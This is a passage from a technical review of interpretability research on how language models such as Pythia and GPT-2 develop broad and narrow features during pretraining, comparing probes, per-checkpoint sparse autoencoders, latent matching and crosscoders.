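Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, compared coarse and fine distinctions across 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small. They looked at the model's next-word predictions after phrases such as "gave away free burritos to the" and "goes to the". Verbs of giving take a recipient, and verbs of motion take a place. For each verb, they averaged the predictions over many sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between every pair of verbs.

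The giving and motion classes separated 50 steps before the verbs within either class began to differ. For another pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray" followed by "with", both changes began together. Verbs within a class never began to differ first, as they would have if the model learned verbs one at a time. The results held for three random seeds. The difference between classes peaked at step 3,000 for giving and motion and at step 1,000 for the other pair, while verbs in the same class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

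Simple counting did not reproduce this order. When Jian and Manning represented each verb by counts of the words around it and gradually added text, the verbs of giving at first differed in idiosyncratic ways and later became more alike. Noise from small counts probably explains part of this result. But it also fits the theory's contrast between networks with one and two layers, where the data alone does not determine the order of learning.

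This is the most direct evidence that a language model refines a category during pretraining, though it covers only four verb classes in one small model. The delay is also so short that a similar one in Pythia would often fall between two checkpoints. A dictionary comparison is more likely to detect the slow divergence of individual verbs that follows.

### Measurements on Pythia checkpoints

A model can represent a distinction before its predictions reflect it. A language model computes its logits by comparing its last hidden vector with a vector for each token. These token vectors make up the readout. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that early in training the readout can't yet express everything in the hidden vectors. After a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are". By step 512, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from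 Pythia-6.9B's hidden vectors whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance.

To test the cause, He and colleagues trained small models whose readouts learned at different speeds. With a faster readout, the gap between probe and prediction closed sooner, and the final losses were almost the same. These tests involve single two-way distinctions, so they don't compare coarse and fine levels. But they raise a doubt about the verb results, which come from GPT-2's predictions. If a readout picks up broad distinctions sooner than narrow ones, a model's predictions could show them in that order even if both appeared in its hidden vectors at the same time.

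He and colleagues also probed the readout itself for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.87 at the end of training. Every category became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. This period overlaps with a wider reorganization of the readout, which occurred between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training according to a dictionary fitted to the readout weights. Token frequency, word length and similar properties did not explain the result.

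All 35 categories are broad, and the study did not test narrower ones within them, so it cannot show whether Pythia-160M learns broad or narrow distinctions first. But the model's readout already separates animal and plant words by step 1,000. If an "animal" latent first appears to separate from a "plant" latent between steps 10,000 and 80,000, the model is therefore unlikely to have learned the difference in that interval. It could still have learned differences between kinds of animal during that time.

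*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measures how much the next-token loss depends on the directions that a probe uses for each of 12 concepts, including parts of speech and broad noun categories. It calls this quantity Concept Energy and corrects it using probes trained on random labels. Across 19 checkpoints, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's success for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. But the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated came before that rise for only 4 concepts in each model.

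This study compares different kinds of concepts rather than levels within one hierarchy. Its most relevant finding is that about 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, with some peaks appearing after the probe's score has leveled off. The loss can therefore keep acting on a concept's directions long after a probe finds the concept. Refinement within the concept could be one reason, but nobody has checked this.

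### Where probes mislead

Probes can find information that the model does not use, and some of it is present before training. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, a probe on an untrained Pythia-6.9B was 92.8% accurate at identifying which of two people would receive an object. Probes can also score well by relying on simple cues. For subject–verb agreement, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports 84.7% accuracy from the last word of the prompt alone, compared with 93% for the probe on the model's activations. Comparing a probe's score with its score at step 0 and with that of a probe given only the words helps expose both problems.

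Narrow categories are also harder to test with probes because they have fewer examples. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem in a model that fills in text over several passes, so its steps are stages of writing rather than training. At the last step, probes identified a word's part of speech 60% of the time but the exact word only 16% of the time. The exact-word probe had to choose among about 3,400 words, and a third of the correct answers never appeared in its training data, so it could not have named them however well the model represented them. The paper therefore treats the size of the gap with caution.

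The same problem affects the WordNet results. He and colleagues had to drop ten of the 45 WordNet categories because they contained too few tokens. One remaining category, nouns for relations, had 24 tokens, many of them variants of the same word that differed only in capitalization or a leading space. When the researchers put all variants of a word in either the training data or the test data, the probe did not rise above chance at any checkpoint. Subdivisions of a category are even smaller, so a probe may find them late or not at all even if the model represents them early.

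## A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Probes can only test distinctions that a researcher has thought of in advance. Sparse dictionaries don't have this limitation, so several groups have fitted one to each of a series of checkpoints and compared the latents. To link latents across checkpoints, they can initialize each SAE with the previous one's weights, so that latent 500 starts as a copy of the previous latent 500, or they can train the SAEs independently and match the latents afterwards. This choice largely determines whether a split would appear in the results and what it would look like.

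### Dictionaries that inherit their latents

Xu and colleagues call the first method SAE-Track. They applied it to Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and to two sizes of GPT-2 that Stanford researchers had retrained, saving 609 checkpoints for each. For Pythia-410M, they covered every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about one in five after that. The first SAE, for the untrained network, was trained on 300 million tokens. Each later one needed only 5 or 15 million, because its training started from weights already fitted to the previous checkpoint.

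The method relies on activations changing slowly between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that, if gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough, one training step moves an activation vector by less than a chosen amount $\epsilon$. But over $n$ steps the bound grows to $n\epsilon$, and most of the checkpoints they used are 1,000 to 5,000 steps apart. The theorem therefore makes inheritance plausible but does not guarantee that it works across such gaps.

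To interpret the latents, they read the passages that activated each one most strongly. Token-level latents respond mainly to one token, such as "century", while concept-level latents respond to several related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". In the initial warm-up phase, some latents are already token-level and the rest look like noise. In the emergent phase, concept-level latents form, around steps 5,000 to 11,000 in their Pythia-410M examples. In the convergent phase, both kinds settle.

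Xu and colleagues also followed 256 randomly chosen latents by index number and found three patterns. A latent is "maintaining" if it keeps responding to the same token, "shifting" if it moves from one token to another or to a concept, and "grouping" if it starts as noise and becomes coherent.

They also checked the phases with a measure that relies less on reading passages. For each latent, they took the 25 inputs that activated it most at the final checkpoint. They then measured how similar the model's activation vectors for those inputs were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with those for random inputs. The similarity was high from the start for token-level latents and rose gradually for concept-level latents. This is good evidence that the model itself changed, since the measure can use the model's activations directly.

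But this measure works backwards from the final latents, so it can miss refinement. For example, a latent might end up firing only on commas in lists. Its inputs would be similar from the beginning because they are all commas, and the measure would not detect that list commas had later moved away from other commas.

### Why an inherited latent cannot become two

In SAE-Track, every SAE has the same number of latents, and each latent has exactly one successor. Suppose that latent 500 fires on all commas, and the model then learns to distinguish list commas from commas that close a clause. Latent 500 can narrow to list commas, but the clause commas need a different latent, perhaps number 12,000, which used to respond to something else. Xu and colleagues would probably classify latent 500 as maintaining, because it still fires on commas, and latent 12,000 as shifting. These two histories don't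 show that latent 12,000 took over the clause commas from latent 500.

A researcher could find the connection by comparing every latent with every earlier one instead of matching latents by number. The inherited dictionaries allow this, but Xu and colleagues did not set out to count splits.

Inheritance may also delay or prevent a split. The new SAE starts close to the old solution, and latent 12,000 has to lose its old role before it can represent clause commas. If every small step in that direction raises the loss, training will leave the latent where it is, even if the new arrangement would be better overall. Using a dead latent for clause commas is no easier, because it receives no gradient while it stays off.

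But inheritance avoids introducing new randomness at every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues report a control that they take to show that the convergence of latents is not an artifact of the method. They still describe strict tracking across checkpoints as impractical because latents shift so much, and they present SAE-Track as a tool for study.

### Matching independent dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues avoided inheritance by training independent TopK SAEs, with $k = 32$, at seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They recorded every latent's activation on the same 20,000 tokens. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents one-to-one so that the total correlation between matched latents' activations was as high as possible. They counted a matched pair as one continuing latent if its correlation was at least 0.5. Otherwise,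 they counted the earlier latent as having died and the later one as newly born.

Matching latents across checkpoints by their firing patterns works better than matching them by direction, because a latent's direction can change while its meaning stays the same. Xu and colleagues saw decoder directions drift long after the latents' meanings had stabilized. Stecher and colleagues found that the most persistent latents in their study had nearly their final firing patterns by step 1,000, when their directions were still close to random. They selected these latents for stable firing, which favors this result, but matching by direction would evidently have missed many of them.

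However, one-to-one pairing cannot record that one latent became several. Suppose that a comma latent fires with constant strength on a share $q$ of tokens, and a narrower latent later fires on a fraction $f$ of those tokens. The correlation between them is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{f(1-q)}{1-fq}},$$

or roughly $\sqrt{f}$ when $q$ is small. If two latents divide the commas equally, each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the old one. The algorithm can pair only one of them with it, so the other looks like an unrelated birth. If four latents divide the commas equally and $q$ is 1%, as in the worked example, each correlation is 0.498. All four fall just short of the threshold, and the comma latent seems to have died.

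The four new latents would not count as births. Stecher and colleagues treat a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens, and each of the four fires on 0.25%. With 32 of 49,152 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on 0.065% of tokens, so the cutoff is nearly eight times the average. At the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M, 2,408 latents across the four layers meet the cutoff, or 1.2% of the total. A child latent never fires more often than its parent, so the cutoff tends to remove the latents that would reveal a split.

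The SAEs also trained very briefly. The stated 4,000 steps of 64 activation vectors each come to 256,000 vectors, or about five per latent, and an appendix gives the total as only 128,000. The paper is also inconsistent about dictionary width, giving 64 latents per dimension in the methods and 4 in a table caption. The Pythia-160M results must come from the larger dictionaries, because they include a latent numbered 48,496 and the smaller dictionaries would have only 3,072 latents.

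### Births, deaths and "differentiation"

The paper counts events by token, so a newborn latent that fires on 200 tokens counts as 200 birth events. The table gives these counts in thousands, summed over four layers.

| Model and steps | Births | Deaths | "Differentiation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 0 to 1,000 | 1,288 | 225 | 339 |
| Pythia-160M, 1,000 to 10,000 | 154 | 77 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M, 10,000 to 143,000 | 91 | 366 | 268 |
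| Pythia-410M, 0 to 1,000 | 1,414 | 306 | 431 |
| Pythia-410M, 1,000 to 10,000 | 287 | 115 | 279 |
| Pythia-410M, 10,000 to 143,000 | 82 | 136 | 173 |

The number of births falls steeply after step 1,000. For each model, the first two rows each come from a single comparison with the same SAE settings, so a constant amount of chance disagreement could not produce the drop. The drop supports the view that the model's representations change most at the start of training.

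The fall in births per training step is harder to interpret. By these counts, the rate for Pythia-160M falls about 75-fold between the first two periods, but the second period is nine times as long. If some births in every comparison are due to chance, dividing by a longer interval makes the model look more stable even if it isn't.

In the paper, "differentiation" usually means that a continuing latent has lost the narrower latents it contained and become a leaf, not that it has split. A leaf is a latent with a containment index of zero. The paper defines this index as the fraction of one latent's tokens on which another latent also fires, yet it calls a latent a root if its index is at least 10 and reports one with an index of 243. A fraction cannot exceed 1, so these values make sense only if the index counts the narrower latents that a latent contains.

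A latent can therefore "differentiate" without any change in its own firing if the narrower latents inside it drop below the 0.5% cutoff. Conversely, if a comma latent survives and the dictionary gains two new latents for particular uses of commas, the comma latent contains more latents than before, so the scheme tends to record a broadening. Neither the number of births nor the number of differentiation events measures how often one latent was replaced by several.

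### The growing hierarchy

The finding that most resembles refinement involves latents that Stecher and colleagues call persistent carriers, which have an unbroken chain of matches through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 and Pythia-410M has 49, and most were present by step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues link a broad latent to a narrower one if the narrower one fires mostly on tokens where the broad one also fires. They then measure the share of active latents they can reach from the carriers through these links. That share grows from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training in Pythia-160M, and from 23% to 53% in Pythia-410M. They conclude that later development builds on the early latents, with new latents forming as more specific versions of old ones.

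The counts for Pythia-160M give a less orderly picture.

| Step | Active latents, all four layers | Active latents in layer 11 | Latents in the hierarchy | Share in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,198 | 758 | 987 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3,606 | 838 | 1,202 | 33% |
| 40,000 | 3,054 | 578 | 1,433 | 47% |
| 80,000 | 3,115 | 612 | 1,396 | 45% |
| 120,000 | 2,295 | 39 | 1,415 | 62% |
| 143,000 | 2,408 | 37 | 1,535 | 64% |

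The share rose most between steps 80,000 and 120,000, from 45% to 62%, though the hierarchy gained only 19 latents. It rose because the number of active latents fell by 820, with 573 of those losses in layer 11. If the number of active latents had stayed at its step-1,000 level, the final share would have been 48%, so about half of the overall growth comes from the drop in active latents.

The hierarchy gained 446 latents by step 40,000, but not necessarily because parents acquired children. Only 37 of the 51 carriers existed at step 1,000, so later checkpoints had more starting points. The researchers also recalibrated the threshold for a link at every checkpoint to limit false links, so the same two firing patterns could be linked at one checkpoint and not at another.

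The links rarely connect a category with its subcategories. The paper defines them as running from one layer to a later one, so parent and child come from different dictionaries and neither could have split off from the other. A detailed example breaks this rule by listing descendants in layers 2, 5 and 8 for a latent in layer 8. That latent responds to words such as "If" and "However" at the start of a sentence. Its descendants include latents for text around slashes and for past-tense verbs, and Stecher and colleagues consider only three of the descendants genuine specializations.

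Removing all 51 carriers together raised Pythia-160M's prediction loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for 49 similarly broad but less persistent latents and about zero for narrow ones. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, but the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. So the carriers probably matter for the model's predictions. In Pythia-160M, though, nearly all of the effect came from 19 carriers that respond to things like broken characters and separators. Removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, changed the loss by 0.001 nats. These results aren't evidence that the model started with broad concepts and divided them into narrower ones.

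### The check against absorption

Stecher and colleagues considered whether absorption could explain their hierarchy. For each link, they compared the eight tokens that most strongly activate the parent with the eight that most strongly activate the child. They called a link "taxonomic", the kind they associated with absorption, if the two lists shared at least half of their tokens. Of the 916 links in the carriers' hierarchy, 99.6% did not meet this condition, and the two lists had on average fewer than 0.5 tokens in common.

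This test cannot rule out absorption, because an absorbed parent does not fire where its child fires, which would produce low overlap. For example, "short" would not appear among the top tokens of the "s" latent that Chanin and colleagues found. A fully absorbed pair would have no link to test, since a link requires the parent to fire on most of the child's tokens. A better test would look for the parent's direction in the child's decoder column, as Chanin and colleagues did with their letter probes.

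A genuine parent and its child also often have low overlap. A punctuation latent may fire on commas but fire most strongly on semicolons and dashes, so commas never reach its top eight.

### A layer whose geometry changed

A change in the shape of the activations can transform a dictionary, as happened in layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents there fell from 612 to 39. By the end of training there were 37, and they fired on every token. The model's prediction loss kept falling throughout, which is evidence against counting the missing latents as deaths, as if the model had forgotten hundreds of features.

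Stecher and colleagues also measured the activations without an SAE. The average vector length rose from 62 to 99 in layer 11 but fell in the other three layers. The largest entry shrank from 108 to 15. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variation, fell from 84 to 28 and then to 13 at the last checkpoint. With ten times as much training, the SAE had 38 active latents instead of 37, so short training did not cause the low count.

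A likely explanation is that a few directions came to dominate the reconstruction error. The SAE then used its 32 active latents on those directions and no longer assigned any to weaker components. This would be the same mechanism that produced the apparent merge in the worked example. The model did change, but the dictionary cannot show whether the model lost the features that the missing latents had described. Probes for some of those features, trained before and after the collapse, could show whether it did.

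Low rank alone does not make an SAE fail. A middle layer of Pythia-410M reached an effective rank of 6, and its SAE still worked. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure in Pythia-160M to a combination of falling rank, disappearing outlier entries and a rotation toward the directions the model uses to predict the next word.

Xu and colleagues had a related problem with their smaller GPT-2 model, in which nearly all activation vectors briefly pointed the same way early in training. Their tracking became unstable around that point, even though each SAE had inherited its weights. Only this one of their five models was severely affected.

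### The seed baseline

Two dictionaries can differ a great deal even when they are trained on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the feed-forward part of one layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one twice, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

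Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared for dictionaries with 131,072 latents. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of latents that had a counterpart in another SAE. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. If the two SAEs had come from different checkpoints, a researcher might have concluded that the model learned about these citations between those checkpoints. So a new latent that is easy to interpret is weak evidence that the model has a new feature.

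The 42% figure cannot simply be applied to the SAEs of Stecher and colleagues, because the baseline depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and with a larger $k$, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. The SAEs of Stecher and colleagues are wider than the ones behind the 42% figure, use TopK and trained on roughly a thirty-thousandth as much data, all of which should lower the overlap. But Stecher and colleagues also examined a different part of the model, accepted weaker matches and kept only latents that fire frequently. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the latents that fired most often tended to appear with every seed and the rarest with no other seed, although many unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones.

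It does show how much turnover could arise by chance. Suppose that each of the 3,198 latents active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 had an independent 42% chance of being matched in each of the five later comparisons. About 42 would be matched in all five, and Stecher and colleagues found 37. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since some latents are much easier to match than others and the matching rules differ. Still, the small number of latents matched throughout is not enough to show that the model kept replacing its features.

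The same caution applies to which latents survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter of latents with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the narrowest. The model may keep its broad features for longer, or common latents may match more often between separately trained SAEs.

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more random seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent carriers varied by at most 12%, and at least 70% of the carriers were broad, early latents every time. In Pythia-410M, removing the carriers always did more damage than removing the less persistent broad latents. The general pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on one seed. They also ran a control with more SAE training.

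However, similar totals do not mean that the same latents reappeared. Training two SAEs on one checkpoint and matching them by the rule used across checkpoints would show how many births and deaths to expect when the model has not changed, but this comparison is missing. The described runs also all use 64 latents per dimension, so they don't show whether the apparent changes depend on SAE width.

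The baseline would remain under a different pairing algorithm. Paulo and Belrose also paired each latent with its nearest counterpart, allowing several latents to share one partner, and found nearly the same overall agreement. The two methods differ more for counting splits, because only nearest-counterpart matching can pair several later latents with one earlier latent. But two seeds can also divide the same feature differently, so a count of such cases needs a seed baseline too. He et al. cite this dependence on seeds as a reason to fit a single dictionary to all checkpoints instead of separate ones.

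### Comparing populations of latents

Another option is to compare the overall mix of latents instead of following individual ones. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* for a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained independent TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, at six checkpoints from step 10 to step 988,240. They classified each latent by the language of the passages that activated it most. A latent counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of those passages were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

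At the earliest checkpoints, most latents were mixed because they fired on unrelated fragments. By the middle of training, many more latents responded to a single language. One fired on the word "known", and another on the Japanese word for equipment. Late in training, the share of mixed latents rose again, but these now responded to the same meaning in both languages. For example, one fired where a text defines a term, in either English or Japanese. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, 2025), a later version of the study, adds that this bilingual tendency is particularly clear in the middle layers and stronger in larger models.

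Inaba and colleagues also sorted the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. Token-level latents became more common first, then concept-level ones. With only 100 latents per checkpoint, small differences in the share of each type could be due to sampling, and the researchers acknowledge that the sorting was subjective.

Overall shares should depend less on the random seed than individual latents do. But they cannot show where a latent found at a late checkpoint came from. The bilingual latent for definitions might be new, or it might have replaced an English latent and a Japanese one. Inaba and colleagues also used the same width and $k$ at all six checkpoints, so the amount of splitting and merging in their dictionaries could have shifted as the model changed.

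Inaba and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report that features for single tokens come before features for broader concepts, which seems to contradict the evidence that networks learn coarse distinctions first. Different starting points may explain this. The network that Saxe and colleagues studied treats all items alike at first, but a language model's random embeddings already distinguish every token. "Cat" and "dog" have different embeddings before training, so the model has to learn what they have in common. It also has to learn to separate different uses of the same token, such as a comma. So we should expect some latents to broaden and others to narrow. A count of token-level and concept-level latents will mostly reflect the broadening, because a latent for all commas and a latent for list commas are both token-level.

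### One late dictionary for every checkpoint

Training only one SAE avoids matching altogether. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, fitted a dictionary to the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints. The dictionary had 512 latents, of which only 211 fired during its training, and allowed one active latent per input. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions. A language model labelled the latents, and the researchers linked them to nine subjects, such as physics and history, by comparing the labels with the subjects' names. Some links are loose; for example, a latent labelled "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counts toward biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

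Fewer than 3% of the subject latents were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active by the end. In between, the share dropped by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Latents for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy began to activate early, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business stayed inactive until about step 10,000.

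These dates show when the model's activations began to line up with the final dictionary, which may be later than when the model learned the subjects. If the model already represented history at step 5,000, but along different directions, it would not activate the final history latents. The sudden drop and recovery look more like a change of directions than like the model forgetting and relearning a third of its subjects.

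The study's results across layers support the same conclusion. Latents from the earliest layers mostly stopped activating in the middle of the network and became active again at the end. The last layer could hardly recover the information if the middle layers had lost it, so the model probably carried it through those layers in a form that the latents did not detect.

The results across model sizes have a similar weakness. Sawmya and colleagues rotated the activations of smaller models to align with those of Pythia-12B, and found that the share of active subject latents jumped from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million. One of their two measures of how well the rotation worked also rises sharply from 410 million parameters onward, so better alignment may explain part of the jump.

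This design cannot show a split, because the same latents are present at every checkpoint. If the model once had a broad feature for science and later developed separate ones for physics and chemistry, a dictionary fitted at the end might contain latents only for physics and chemistry. Both features would then seem to have formed without a broader one before them.

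## One shared dictionary fitted to many checkpoints

Dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint have to be matched afterward, and a dictionary fitted only to the last checkpoint can miss features that the model had earlier. A crosscoder avoids both problems by fitting one set of latents to all the checkpoints. Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model's layers or to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version. They began applying them to pretraining checkpoints in 2025.

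### The shared code and the separate decoders

Let $x_t$ be the activation vector for one token at checkpoint $t$. In the form that Ge and colleagues use, the crosscoder reads the vectors from all checkpoints together and computes a single code:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^t x_t + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector with a decoder specific to that checkpoint:

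$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}^t z + b_{\text{dec}}^t.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. If $d_i^t$ is the decoder column of latent $i$ at checkpoint $t$, training minimizes

$$\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(z_i \lVert d_i^t \rVert\big).$$

If $\Omega$ returns its input unchanged, the right-hand term is an L1 penalty.

Each latent has one activation per token, but its decoder column can have a different direction and length at each checkpoint. If the model lacks a feature at some checkpoint, a long column there would increase the error and the penalty, so training shrinks the column toward zero. Researchers therefore plot the column's length, called the decoder norm, across checkpoints. They take a rise to mean the feature is appearing and a fall to mean it is fading.

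Ge and colleagues tested this reading on their narrowest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, which has 6,144 latents. At every checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether a given latent fires. The correlation between a probe's error and the latent's decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents. A small decoder norm therefore usually means that the feature is harder to find at that checkpoint. They did not report the same test for the wider crosscoders they used for most of their findings.

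### How a split would appear

Because the checkpoints share one code, a latent that fires on all commas at one checkpoint fires on all of them at every checkpoint and cannot gradually narrow to list commas. Refinement has to appear in another way, such as the norms of narrower latents rising while the broad latent's norm holds steady or fades.

The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues allow one exception, because latent $i$ counts as active at checkpoint $t$ only if $z_i \lVert d_i^t \rVert$ exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a comma latent's code is 1.0 on list commas and 0.6 on other commas. With a decoder norm of 1, the latent is active on both, but with a norm of 0.7 it is active only on list commas. A latent can narrow in this way only while its decoder norm is falling.

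A crosscoder can also describe the same refinement in several ways. The commas in the worked example have four uses. At an early checkpoint, the model represents every comma as $p$, and at a late one it represents use $i$ as $p + 0.8c_i$. The table compares three sets of latents that reconstruct every comma perfectly at both checkpoints.

| Arrangement | Latents | L1 cost per comma, both checkpoints | Latents with a nonzero code per comma |
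|---|---|---|---|
| Layered: a latent for $p$ at both checkpoints, plus one for each $c_i$ at the late one | 5 | 2.80 | 2 |
| Replacement: one broad latent at the early checkpoint, four narrow ones at the late one | 5 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Narrow throughout: four narrow latents at both checkpoints | 4 | 2.28 | 1 |

The narrow-throughout arrangement is possible because the encoder also reads the late activations, which contain information about what a comma is for that the early activations lack. At the early checkpoint, each of the four narrow latents has $p$ as its decoder column. All four therefore have a norm of 1, and a plot of norms would make it look as if the model already had a list-comma feature. The refinement is visible only in the directions of the columns, which are identical at the early checkpoint and have a cosine similarity of about 0.61 to one another at the late one.

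The L1 penalty is the same whether the crosscoder replaces a broad latent with four narrow ones or uses the four narrow ones throughout, so the same change in the model can look like either. The penalty also doesn't determine when a replacement occurs. If a checkpoint in between still represents all commas as $p$, the crosscoder can use either the broad latent or the narrow ones there with the same penalty.

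### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of text. Their 32 checkpoints include all 20 available before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The main crosscoders have 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B.

Most latents had one of two histories. Some were present in the untrained network, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. A latent's decoder columns from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it, and the later columns rotated only gradually. This is another reason not to match latents across early checkpoints by direction.

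Most of the latents that emerged during training kept a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. If narrow latents routinely replaced broad ones, many latents would have shorter lifetimes, so such replacement is probably uncommon in that crosscoder. But long lifetimes don't rule out refinement in which the broad latent stays and narrower ones join it.

The researchers also asked a language model to rate 100 latents for complexity, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites diverse contexts. More complex latents tended to peak later in training, with a correlation of 0.309. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when latents peak. The result also doesn't test whether features split, because a more complex latent isn't always narrower. A latent for list commas is both narrower and more complex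 than one for all commas, but a latent for a broad theme would score higher than either.

In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents for repeated sequences and for particular contexts mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The result that looks most like refinement involves subject-verb agreement. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributes to Pythia-160M's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Among the important latents, two for plural nouns emerged first, one of which specializes in plural subjects. Three more emerged later: one for compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", and two for the ends of such phrases, one more accurate than the other. These three alternated as the largest contributor. Removing a few dozen top latents disrupted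 the task, so they matter to the model's behavior.

Still, the two plural-noun latents are the better candidates for parent and child, because a latent for the end of a phrase is not a narrower version of a plural-noun latent. But the study does not show that the specialized plural-noun latent took over part of the general one's role. The two phrase-end latents could reflect an improvement in the model or a division that the crosscoder introduced.

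### Wider crosscoders cut time into more pieces

Ge and colleagues also trained crosscoders with 24,576 latents on every layer of Pythia-160M. Most middle layers showed the same change around step 1,000, including the layer they also studied with four times as many latents, so the turning point is unlikely to depend on width. They did not compare the complexity correlation, the lifetimes or the sequence of agreement latents across widths.

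The researchers did compare widths for one concept. In the widest crosscoder, three latents all fire on long passages of repeated text, but each exists only for its own continuous period of training, with a sharp start and end. The researchers searched crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 latents for similar decoder directions. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented the concept, whatever the width. But in wider crosscoders, more latents represented it at some point in training.

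The checkpoints were the same in every crosscoder, so the number of replacements cannot depend on the model alone. The penalty probably helps explain the pattern. It is calculated separately at each checkpoint and then summed, so two latents that take turns are penalized no more than one that lasts throughout. The main drawback of dividing the concept is that it uses an extra latent, and a wide crosscoder has more of them to spare.

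Ge and colleagues suggest that the model gradually refines when the feature is active, so the crosscoder comes to use separate latents for slightly different patterns. This is compatible with an effect of width. The model may change continuously while the width determines how many latents the crosscoder divides this change among, much as wider dictionaries divided a circle into shorter arcs in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often. These latents also follow one another over the course of training, unlike comma latents that divide the uses of a comma among them.

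### From suffixes to plural nouns

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and asked which latents matter for a particular task. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. For each, they chose checkpoints around large changes in its activations or in its accuracy at matching verbs to subjects. Their main Pythia crosscoder covers checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The first two are at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

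All the crosscoders have 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty. To measure a latent's importance at a checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the latent to zero. They call this the indirect effect, $\text{IE}$. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^t = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^t|}{\sum_s |\text{IE}_i^s|}.$$

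A latent with the values 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 matters little at the first checkpoint and most at the second. To validate the measure, the researchers removed important latents one at a time and compared the effects at pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with these results, compared with 0.787 for relative decoder norms. Decoder norms are therefore a reasonable but less accurate guide to when a latent matters for a task.

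Important latents at the earliest Pythia checkpoint include ones for words ending in "-ans" and "-ists" and for the singular nouns "man" and "woman". By 4 billion tokens, the model also relies on latents for plural nouns that refer to people and for compound nouns. Latents for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs become important later. BLOOM changes similarly, from latents specific to one language toward latents shared by several, although Hindi and Arabic share fewer than the European languages do.

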